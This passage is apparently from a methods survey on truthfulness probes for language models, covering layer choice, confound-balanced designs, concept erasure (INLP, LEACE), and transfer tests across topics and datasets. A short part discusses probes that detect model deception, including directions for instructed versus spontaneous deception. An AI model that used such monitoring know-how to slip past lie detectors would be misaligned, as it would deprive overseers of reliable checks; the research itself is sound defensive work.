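These results are a reason not to pick the layer with the best score on data like the training set. A probe at layer 4 would score well on the city statements but be exactly wrong on their negations. Bürger et al. and Bao et al. used the ratio of between-class to within-class variation, which has a related weakness because it peaks at different layers for different tasks.

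A better rule is to train a probe on the crossed data at every layer, compute its AUROC separately for each stratum of a validation set, and keep the layer whose lowest stratum AUROC is highest. For Llama-3.1-8B and simple facts, this would probably select a layer from about 16 onward. Including one-step arithmetic would move the choice towards layer 25. When the training data contain only affirmative statements, the choice of layer is the main safeguard against inversion, and the researcher needs at least some negated statements to choose the layer.

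Choosing the best of many layers inflates a probe's score. When Vicidomini swapped labels at random within 45 pairs and kept the best of 29 layers, the average AUROC was 0.588, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. The final score should therefore come from facts not used to choose the layer. It should also be reported separately for each stratum. *Social Priors* (2026) did this after fitting t_G to city statements, translations and their negations in Qwen3-32B, reporting an AUROC of 1.0 for affirmative statements and for negated ones.

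### The cost of crossing everything

Each added confound multiplies the number of combinations, or cells. Crossing truth and negation with six topics, three templates, two lengths and two prompts gives 2 × 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 cells. One statement per cell is enough to balance a training set, but measuring the probe in every stratum takes far more. With 50 statements per cell, the test set has 14,400 statements, and the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random would still vary by about 0.06 from one stratum to the next. Reporting results for one or two confounds at a time is more realistic because each stratum is larger. The affirmative stratum, for instance, contains half of all the statements.

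Reusing facts saves research but adds less information than writing the same number of statements about different facts. For example, putting "Paris is in France" and its negation into three templates produces six statements about one fact. Some of the statements needed for balance may also sound odd, since people seldom write that Paris is not in Japan.

Statisticians use fractional designs to leave out some cells in a planned way. The table shows one for truth, negation, length and prompt that uses 8 of the 16 cells. Each entry is the prompt to use for that combination of truth, negation and length.

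| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, short | None | Instruction |
| Affirmative, long | Instruction | None |
| Negated, short | Instruction | None |
| Negated, long | None | Instruction |

Among both the true and the false statements, half are negated, half are long, and half have an instruction. Every pair of these properties is also balanced, so knowing that a statement is negated and long doesn't help predict its label. With truth and six binary confounds, this kind of design needs 16 cells instead of 128.

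In a fractional design, the combination of all three confounds (negation, length and prompt) completely determines the label. A linear probe could exploit this only if the activations had a direction for that combination, which seems unlikely but is possible. More importantly, stratifying by all three confounds together leaves only one label in each stratum. A fractional design is therefore better suited to training than to testing, where the confounds most likely to matter should be fully crossed.

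For the remaining confounds, the writer can assign styles at random. With two equally likely styles, the correlation between truth and style has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 statements and 0.03 with 1,000. Random assignment adds no cells to the design, but it works only for properties the writer can vary without changing whether the statement is true.

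## Removing a confound from the activations

Sometimes researchers cannot rewrite the statements, and matching would discard too many of them. If they know the style of each statement, they can instead remove style from the activations and train the probe on what is left, which is called concept erasure. In the two-variable model of truth and style, this means turning a·y + b·s into a·y.

### Three methods

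Confound regression is common in brain imaging. The researcher takes each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, fits a linear regression that predicts it from the confound, and keeps only the residual. If the matrix C holds the confound (and a column of ones) and the column X_j holds the values of feature j, then

β_j = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX_j, and the corrected feature is X_j − Cβ_j.

When style has two values, this correction subtracts the average activation for a statement's style from that statement's activation. After the correction, no feature correlates with style on the statements used for fitting. The researcher can correct a new statement's activation only if they know its style.

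Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) doesn't require the style of new statements. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe it as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict style from the activations, and call its direction v.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (v·x/|v|²)·v, which removes the part of x that lies along v.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the more common style.

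Each round of INLP removes one dimension. On word vectors, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only linear information.

Least-squares concept erasure replaces the loop with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for both styles, or equivalently when activations and style have zero covariance. It is therefore enough to remove the single direction c = Cov(x, s):

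x' = x − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of all the activations. Of all the linear maps that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

An even simpler method removes c with an orthogonal projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. For a probe trained afterwards, the choice of direction to remove matters, but the choice between LEACE and the simple projection may not. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either one.

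### Removing the wrong direction

It seems natural to remove the direction in which activations differ between the two styles. But when style correlates with truth, that direction isn't b. Statements in style +1 are also true more often, so

Cov(x, s) = b + r·a.

Take r = 0.6 and |b| = 2|a|, and measure lengths in units of |a|. Ignoring noise, a statement's activation has the coordinates (y, 2s) along a and b, and the direction to be removed has the coordinates (0.6, 2). Projecting it out leaves only the perpendicular direction, (2, −0.6)/√4.36, or about (0.958, −0.287). The statement's position along it is

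0.958·y − 0.287·2s ≈ 0.96y − 0.57s.

The score still contains style, with its sign reversed. A linear classifier can't detect style because this reversed term cancels the information about style that truth itself carries. In style +1, y averages 0.6, so the score averages 0.96 × 0.6 − 0.57, which is zero apart from rounding. LEACE and confound regression leave the same mixture, y − r·s, up to a constant factor, whatever the lengths of a and b. When r is 1, y and s are identical, so nothing is left of either.

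The remedy is to estimate the style direction separately among the true statements and among the false ones. Within each class y is constant, so truth drops out:

Cov(x, s | y) = (1 − r²)·b = 0.64b.

Projecting out the style direction b turns (y, 2s) into y alone. If the truth direction a isn't perpendicular to b, the projection also removes the part of a that lies along b. This weakens the truth signal, but no style remains.

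The table gives the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe trained after each kind of removal, with noise of standard deviation |a| in every direction.

| Correlation in the test set (r') | Nothing removed | b + r·a removed | b removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| −0.6 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Removing the wrong direction still helps when the link between style and truth weakens or reverses, but on data like the training set it lowers AUROC from 0.91 to 0.78. A researcher could easily attribute this drop to the loss of style information, although a probe using truth alone reaches 0.92. On reversed data, the error inflates the score because the remaining style information now helps the probe.

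INLP can do worse. In this example, its first classifier finds a direction of roughly (0.37, 2), and removing it leaves about 0.98y − 0.36s. That mixture still correlates with style, so the second round removes it too, leaving no truth signal. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested a variant that avoids this problem by training each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class of the main task. For a truthfulness probe, this means predicting style among only the true or only the false statements.

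No linear method can hide style both overall and within each class without losing the truth signal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* for any two correlated binary labels. If a score separates true from false and carries no other information about style, its average must be higher for the style with a larger share of true statements. Hiding style overall requires the two averages to be equal, which is possible only if the score differs between styles within a class.

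He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the style direction found in each class, at most two directions in total. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The target was a collapsed lung, and the confound was the chest tube doctors use to treat it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Within-class LEACE |
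|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis: linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis: better of linear classifier and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Standard LEACE reduced diagnostic accuracy far more than the within-class version did, and hid the tube no better. The last row also shows that both methods leave nonlinear traces. But the within-class version's advantage depends on a strong correlation. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, it clearly helped only in the most correlated third, and the benefit over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

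### When removal damages a good classifier

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the confound, so a sound method should not have changed their predictions. They trained these classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the confound, then froze them while INLP changed the representations. In one synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the confound was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, and it fell faster the more strongly length and label were correlated. On a dataset of sentence pairs, with negation as the confound, accuracy also fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero.

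Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy. When length and label agreed in 80% of the examples (r = 0.6), accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, the first projections had mixed length into the features the classifier relied on, so changing only the length of a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

Removal would usually do less damage to a truthfulness probe than it did in these results, because a researcher would retrain the probe afterward. Retraining can adapt the probe to mixed features, but it can't recover truth information that the projections have deleted.

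### Lessons from brain imaging

The study of gender and brain size, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, also tested confound regression. Brain size was a strong confound and alone predicted the gender of the 217 participants with an F1 score of about 0.8. Balancing brain size had inflated accuracy by dropping cases that were hard to classify. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier misclassified 75% of the dropped cases and 20% of the retained ones.

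Regressing out the confound on the whole dataset had the opposite fault and pushed accuracy below chance. In simulations with 1,000 pure-noise features and a confound perfectly correlated with the label, accuracy was 0%. The correction drives every feature's correlation with the label towards zero over the full dataset, so a feature that correlates positively in the training part must correlate negatively in the test part. The city statements had a similar problem when a researcher held out one city from a balanced set.

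The solution is to estimate the regression on the training part of each split and apply it unchanged to the test part. This gave chance accuracy on noise and plausible results on the scans, and the study concludes that it was the only adequate method tested. INLP and LEACE should also be fitted only on the training part, because otherwise the test statements can influence what they remove. The case against balancing is weaker for truthfulness datasets written from scratch, since someone who fills in templates doesn't select statements by how easy they are to classify.

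The study deliberately removes all the signal that the target shares with the confound. It leaves out regression estimated within a single class, on the grounds that this method doesn't reveal which source of information the classifier uses. This approach is reasonable for testing whether the activations contain any information about truth that style couldn't explain. But in a probe that people will use, it discards valid evidence of truth and leaves a reversed style signal behind.

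Regression can even add information about the confound, which Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) call confound-leakage. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and the correction subtracts 0.1 from it in one style only. A value of −0.1 or 0.9 then identifies the style. Activations rarely take only two values, but in the chest X-ray study, subtracting the overall difference between images with and without a tube made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within a diagnosis, raising AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) recommends shuffling the features to remove any relation to the target, then running the full analysis. If accuracy is still above chance, the correction may be leaking the confound.

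### Erasure in language-model probes

The closest test for truthfulness probes is in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), which probed Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B for concepts such as occupation and sentiment. The target and the confound agreed in 90% of the training texts. Klein projected out the confound's within-class directions before fitting a logistic regression, then edited only the confound in new texts and measured how much the probe's score changed.

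For Qwen, changing the gender in a biography moved a surgeon-or-nurse score by 22% of the gap between the two occupations without erasure and 7% with it. Adding or removing first-person wording in product reviews moved a sentiment score by 17% without erasure and 7% with it. The AUROC for the target was nearly the same with and without erasure, so it did not reflect this improvement. Training on texts in which the confound and target were uncorrelated removed most of the systematic effect in these settings without any erasure.

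Work on truth and deception has used erasure mainly to study directions, as Ying and colleagues did to look for general and specific kinds of truth. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two deception directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one from responses where the model was told to deceive and one from scenarios that only gave it an incentive to. For fabricated answers, the two directions had a cosine of 0.52, and projecting out the direction that distinguishes the two settings raised that cosine. This is consistent with the setting being a confound, but a higher cosine doesn't by itself mean that a probe trained in one setting will work better in the other.

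*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) explores a related approach, training deception probes on a selected subset of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The choice of components matters. In the two-variable model, dropping the largest component because style dominates it leaves 0.94y − 0.66s, which contains even more reversed style than what remains after removing b + r·a.

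### When to use erasure

Erasure suits existing data in which the confound is known, labelled and only partly correlated with truth. Unlike matching, it keeps every statement. It can't help when truth and style are perfectly correlated.

Estimating b accurately also takes many statements. Suppose a researcher estimates b from 500 true statements in each style, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, each with noise of standard deviation |a|. Even if |b| = 2|a|, the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.70 with b, and projecting it out leaves 71% of the length of b. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the error may be smaller, but a few dozen statements that break the usual pairing of style and truth won't be enough.

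Stratified training is often simpler than erasure. Within one style, the difference between the average true and the average false activation is 2a, so averaging this difference over the two styles gives a probe along a. If a and b are perpendicular, erasure adds nothing. If they overlap, the stratified probe's score still shifts with style, and erasure removes this shift but also some of the truth signal. The loss can be substantial. In restaurant reviews, Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the directions for sentiment about service (the target) and sentiment about food (the confound). Projecting out a direction with such a cosine leaves 56% to 76% of the target direction's length. Erasure makes most sense when the probe will use one cut-off for text in several styles.

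Whichever method the researcher chooses, the check should use held-out statements and look for style within each label class, with both a linear classifier and a small neural network. After LEACE, an optimally fitted linear classifier for style has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the statements used to fit the erasure, whether or not the removal was useful. Kumar and colleagues add a test of the finished probe, which compares its accuracy on the statements where style and truth disagree with that of a clean probe trained on one style only:

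spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

If the probe gets 60% of these statements right and the clean probe gets 80%, the result is 0.25, and the first probe probably still relies on style.

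## Testing a probe on topics and datasets it was not trained on

Matching, stratification and erasure deal only with confounds the researcher has listed. A test on a different dataset can also expose unlisted ones, if their correlation with truth differs there. Statements held out from the training dataset can't do this, because style and truth are as strongly correlated in them as in the rest (r' = r in the two-variable model). A dataset written by other people on another subject will usually have a different r'.

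### What to hold out

A random split of the rows often leaves near copies of the test statements in the training set. The "larger than" dataset of Marks and Tegmark has 1,980 statements, one for every ordered pair of 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Each number appears in 88 statements, so after a random 80/20 split, a typical test number also appears in about 70 training statements. To test on new numbers, a researcher could hold out ninety-one to ninety-nine, train on the 1,260 statements that contain none of them, test on the 72 that contain only them, and discard the 648 mixed ones.

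| Held out | What is new in the test | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Very little | Names, topic, template, authors |
| Names, such as cities | The names | Topic, template, authors |
| Topics | Names and vocabulary | The recipe for making false statements, and often the template |
| Templates or formats | The phrasing | The facts, unless the researcher holds them out too |
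| Sources or whole datasets | Most of the above | Anything that goes with truth in all the datasets |

The limitation in the last row applies to all such tests. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers can only use statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also commonly believed. A probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed would therefore pass a test on any of the usual datasets.

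The researcher also has to fix the layer, the cut-off and every other setting without looking at the target. With six topics, this can work as follows:

1. Set one topic aside for the final test.
2. For each layer, train a probe on four of the other five topics and score it on the fifth. Rotate until each of the five has been the fifth.
3. Keep the layer with the best average, retrain on all five topics, and set the cut-off using only them.
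4. Score the topic from step 1 once. Then start again with a different topic set aside.

For a 32-layer model this means training 966 probes, which is affordable because linear probes train quickly.

### A shifted cut-off and a wrong direction

Accuracy alone can't show why a probe did badly on a new dataset. The table gives three probes whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

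| Mean score of true statements | Mean score of false statements | Accuracy, cut-off at zero | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 58% | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 58% | 0.61 |
| −1 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 |

The probe with an AUROC of 0.92 has a good direction, and moving its cut-off to 2 would raise its accuracy to 84%. Moving the cut-off to any value would not help the probe with an AUROC of 0.61 much. Reporting both AUROC and accuracy lets readers distinguish these two cases.

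Centring the data is a common way to avoid shifts between datasets. Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean activation and use probes without a constant term, so the cut-off falls at the average score. This requires no labels, but it does require a batch of statements of which about half are true. Suppose the class means are 1 and −1 and 80% of the batch is true. The average score is then 0.6, and using that as the cut-off lowers accuracy from 84% to 71%. Their datasets are balanced, which avoids this problem, but someone checking answers one at a time can't centre them this way. Accuracy at the cut-off from the training data is therefore worth reporting too.

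A transfer score also needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the target dataset itself, because the target may simply be harder. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a text classifier trained to guess a user's gender from conversations written by GPT-3.5 was 95% accurate on other GPT-3.5 conversations and 76% accurate on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. A classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat conversations reached only 77% on them, so nearly all of the drop comes from the harder test set, although the paper takes drops like this as a sign that the classifiers partly learned GPT-3.5's style. For age, the three accuracies are 98%, 88% and 93%, so the harder test set explains only about half of the drop.

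### Held-out topics

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on five of their six topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. The table shows its accuracy with activations from the 20th layer of OPT-6.7B, a model Meta released in 2022. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model.

| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7B | BERT |
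|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Companies | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Inventions | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Scientific facts | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Chemical elements | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.54 |

With Llama-2-7B the average rose to 0.83.

Azaria and Mitchell reported results for all five layers they tried, and the 20th did best on the test topics. Picking the best layer after seeing the test scores can inflate the result, but it probably didn't here. For each test topic, the 20th layer also has the best average on the other five topics, so a researcher who used only those five to choose a layer would probably have chosen it too.

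The uncertainty of the 0.71 depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to. If all 6,084 statements were independent, the 95% interval would be about one percentage point either way. Statements about the same city or company aren't independent, so an interval for these six topics should come from resampling whole entities, or whole questions if the dataset consists of answers. For a claim about new topics, the sample is six numbers, one per topic, ranging from 0.61 to 0.81. A standard interval for their mean runs from about 0.61 to 0.80, and adding thousands of statements about cities would barely narrow it.

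For five of the six topics, Azaria and Mitchell made false statements by replacing the correct property with one from another row of the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". In every topic, a true statement joins two things that belong together, so a probe that detects close association rather than truth would also transfer to held-out topics.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes on LLaMA-30B and again got good results on held-out topics. But when they tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six did worse than chance. They then added affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with several hundred negated statements about a different topic, but accuracy was still poor. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in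 slightly different data.

### Transfer compared with wording alone

Marks and Tegmark changed the topic and the template together by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on all the others. *How High Is 0.6?* later added a wording-only baseline to four of these transfers by training text classifiers on the same source dataset as the probe and testing them, without retraining, on the same target.

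| Training data | Test data | Wording-only accuracy | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

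The probe trained on number comparisons classified 97% of the translation statements correctly, even though the two kinds of statements have almost nothing in common. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false because of the order of two numbers, while "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" is false because of what a word means. The wording of the number statements predicts truth well within their own datasets but is useless for translations.

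The baseline of 0.49 is easy to beat, because a text classifier can't transfer what it learned about number words to sentences that contain none. This baseline rules out n-grams as the explanation, but not text probability, which correlates with truth at 0.95 in the plain translations. The transfer to negated translations is more convincing, because truth and text probability correlate at −0.89 there, so a probe that mainly detected likely text would have got most statements wrong.

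In the last two rows of the table, the training data contain only one half of a pair of opposites. *How High Is 0.6?* doesn't calculate a share of headroom for these transfers, because a baseline far below chance means that the cues have reversed. It is better to compare the probe directly with chance. The 13B probe transferred fairly well from plain to negated cities by this measure, but the 70B probe was inverted, although probes on larger models generally transferred better in the study.

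### Why memorised pairs invert

The baseline of 0.35 on the negated cities is surprising, since wording doesn't predict truth in either city dataset. The text classifier behind it is a collection of small decision trees, which can learn combinations of words, for example that a training statement with "Paris" and "France" is true. The negated dataset repeats every city–country pair from the training data, with "not" added and the label flipped. The classifier therefore labels "The city of Paris is not in France" as true, and it makes the same kind of mistake on every pair it has memorised.

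If it has memorised a share m of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is (1 − m)/2, so memorising 30% of the pairs is enough to lower accuracy to 0.35. A linear text classifier, which adds up separate weights for short runs of letters and words, can't store such combinations well and stayed near chance, at 0.47.

A probe can also memorise its training statements, especially a logistic probe trained on fewer statements than each activation has dimensions. So if a probe tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true, the language model may represent pairs such as Paris and France as closely associated, or the probe may have memorised them. To find out which, a researcher can split the cities into two groups, train on plain statements about one group and test on negated statements about the other. The probe can't have memorised the test pairs, so if accuracy is still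 far below chance, the association is the more likely cause.

When Levinstein and Herrmann first tested their probes on negated scientific facts, they had left scientific facts out of the training data, so memorisation can't explain why the probes failed. In the follow-up, they included the affirmative version of each test statement in the training data. They took the poor results as further evidence against the probes, but adding those statements may itself have lowered the score.

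Bao and colleagues also used the same facts for training and testing when they measured transfer from affirmative to negated statements. The failures they found in weaker models may therefore partly come from memorisation.

Memorisation can also make transfer look better than it is. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs of those statements joined by "and" or "or", which gives an advantage to a probe that has memorised the statements. All four types of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, and they did better on "and" than on "or" for three topics.

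For joined statements, an AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline. In Marks and Tegmark's "and" dataset, each part is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that half of the joined statements are true. A probe that responds only to the second part, and classifies it perfectly, would correctly label every true joined statement and the 59% of false ones whose second part is false, giving an AUROC of 0.79. The "or" dataset mirrors this design, so the same kind of probe would get the same AUROC there. A probe has to score well above 0.79 on these datasets before the result is evidence that it responds to the truth of the whole sentence.

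### Training on many datasets

Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe averaged 54% on eight other datasets, so they tried training on many datasets at once. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained on 41, and tested on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task: answering questions from memory, summarizing, and completing a text. They used only the training tasks to choose which parts of the model to probe and all other settings.

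The table shows average accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat on the eight test datasets, as the training data come closer to the test data.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of task only | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Also other datasets for the same kind of task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Also other rows of the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

When trained only on other tasks, both probes did better than asking the model whether the answer was correct (64.8%) or using the probability of the answer (60.9%). Mass-mean probes reached 73.9% on Llama-2-13B-chat and 77.1% on Mistral-7B.

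Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the two-variable model, in which enlarging a dataset doesn't reduce the share of style in the direction, but combining datasets with different styles lets the style terms partly cancel.

The logistic probe gained almost eight points from training on other rows of the test dataset, while the mass-mean probe gained about two. More than half of the logistic probe's gain came from the two summarization datasets. On XSum, one of the two, the probe's accuracy rose from 66% to 90%. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write the false answers when a dataset had none of its own, so the true and false texts in those datasets have different authors. A probe can learn this difference from a few hundred examples.

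The same authorship cue appears in the training tasks and some of the test tasks, so it could also have helped with the transfer to new tasks. It can't be the main explanation, though, because the mass-mean probe averaged 71.5% on the four test datasets that come with their own wrong answers (SciQ, Story Cloze, HellaSwag and COPA) and 69.4% on the other four.

Another problem is that the "correct" answer in these datasets isn't always a true statement. In Story Cloze, for instance, the task is to pick the right ending to an invented short story, and neither ending is a fact about the world. A probe that does well on it may be detecting plausibility rather than truth.

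Liu and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed cut-off but not AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the TruthfulQA probe's failure came from a wrong direction and how much from a shift in its scores. Training on 41 datasets may have helped partly by finding a cut-off that suits more formats.

### From statements to answers

Most people who want a truthfulness probe want to check a model's answers, but most training data consist of short statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using affirmative and negated statements about six topics, then applied them to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to the model's own answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. The probes worked on both, and usually worked better when the prompt contained a few solved examples. On MMLU, getting three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference.

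Probes trained on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC on held-out MMLU questions than the probes trained on simple statements. One explanation is that a model of this size doesn't know many of the answers, so the MMLU labels often don't match any information in its activations. The model is more likely to know whether simple statements about cities and animals are true, so these statements may be better training data even for a probe that will be used on exam questions.

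Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers. The model answered each TriviaQA question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. This works out to accepting 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors, but choosing one requires labelled answers from the new dataset.

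In the test on news summaries, the true summaries came from one dataset and the false ones from a separate collection of annotated errors, so the two classes may differ in style. The probe couldn't have learned this difference in training, but it could still separate the classes by style if it learned a related feature, such as text probability. The wording of the target dataset therefore needs checking as well.

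Two other studies found more limited transfer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) trained probes to detect a model's own errors and found that they transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio et al., 2025) built more realistic true and false statements, including some from models' own answers, and found that transfer to the model-generated ones remained difficult. A model's own errors are usually more plausible than false statements made by inserting a randomly chosen country, so they are a harder and more relevant test.

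### Which changes probes survive

The models in these studies are much less capable than those of late 2026, and the oldest results are mainly of historical interest. The exact scores may not hold for newer models, but the order of difficulty is fairly consistent.

| Change between training and test | Usual result |
|---|---|
| New topic, with the same kind of affirmative statement | Above chance, but with large differences between topics |
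| New topic and template, after training on statements and their opposites | Almost no loss on simple facts in Llama-2-13B and 70B |
| From statements to questions and answers | Above chance, with a cut-off that may no longer fit |
| From statements to their opposites, with no opposites in training | Anything from good transfer to complete inversion |
| From recalling one fact to counting or multi-step arithmetic | A large drop |
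| From factual errors to lies told to agree with the user | Close to chance |

Probes seem to transfer best when the features that correlated with truth in training still do in the test, and when judging the statements requires the same kind of computation from the model. Differences in vocabulary seem to matter less. Probes transferred at 97% between number comparisons and Spanish translations, which have almost no words in common. In the 13B model, probes failed to transfer between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, even though these differ in only one word.

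Researchers can reduce the reversed associations by adding opposite statements to the training data. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the plain ones, transfer improved mostly on other negated statements, as one would expect if the probe had learned to handle "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved average performance on the other datasets, most of which contain no comparisons. That gain is harder to explain by familiarity with the test format, and it suggests that adding opposites removed something misleading from the probe's direction.

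## What a failed transfer shows

When a probe does badly on a new dataset, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The probe learned a confound that is missing from the new data or reversed in it.
- The model has several truth directions, and the new data need a different one.
- The model doesn't represent whether the new statements are true.
- The new text carries less of the information needed to judge it, for example because typos have garbled the names.

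The right response to a failed transfer depends on its cause. Cleaner training data can remove a confound, and more varied training data can cover several truth directions. If the model doesn't represent truth for the statements being tested, no probe will find it. If the text has become unreadable, the test is not a fair measure of the probe.

### Retraining on the new data

The most useful check is to train a second probe on part of the new dataset and test it on the rest. In Poulis and colleagues' counting tasks, the retrained probe did much better than the transferred one, so the transferred probe had missed information about truth. On three-step arithmetic preceded by "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on the task had an AUROC of only 0.59, so there was little for a transferred probe to detect. With other instructions, probes trained on this arithmetic transferred much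 better to simple facts. A retrained probe's failure is therefore evidence about one layer, token position and prompt, not about all the information in the model.

Probes trained on plain statements often fail on negated ones, but *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found that new probes trained on negated statements did as well as probes trained and tested on the originals. So the model does represent the truth of negated statements, but the first probes learned a direction that fails on them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* accordingly recommends reporting results for both one frozen direction and refitted probes before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

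A retrained probe can also score well by learning the new dataset's confounds, so its score needs to be compared with the wording-only baseline for that dataset.

### The case for separate directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that models have many truth directions with little in common. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, ranging from trivia and biology to mathematical word problems. They used another language model to mark the answers and trained a separate probe for each dataset to predict which were correct.

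Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but most other transfers failed. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. They also built a probe for each task from the best weighted combination of the other six probes. It performed worse than a probe trained on the task itself, so the task's direction lies partly outside the space that the other six span.

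Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report even lower cosines in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They computed a direction for each of three datasets, science questions (ARC), high-school biology questions (MMLU) and TruthfulQA, by taking the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. In three of five models, every pair of directions had a cosine between −0.16 and 0.16. The ARC direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer, while a direction computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38 to 52.

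These results don't rule out confounds. Seven separately trained probes can learn seven different confounds, and their directions would then differ even if the model had a single truth direction. TruthfulQA is an obvious candidate for a confounded dataset, given how well its wording alone predicts the labels. Armstrong and colleagues interpret their TruthfulQA direction as "calibrated truthfulness", but it could partly be a direction for negation, and comparing it with text probability doesn't settle whether it is.

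### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

Suppose two researchers each sample 500 true and 500 false statements from the same source, and the data follow the two-variable model without its style term, with noise of standard deviation |a| in each of the 4,096 numbers. Their difference-of-means probes estimate the same direction, but the cosine between the two probes will be only about 0.20 because each picks up different noise. Each probe has an AUROC of about 0.73 both on its own source and on the other researcher's data, so neither performs worse when transferred.

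Armstrong and colleagues found that the ARC and biology directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B are nearly perpendicular. But the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points, while the biology direction didn't raise it at all. They attribute this to the small biology sample, which had only 10 to 30 questions per subject. The small sample may also explain the low cosine between the two directions.

Another problem is that activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. Probe weights in the remaining dimensions barely affect any score, but they count fully in an ordinary cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by including Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

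cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

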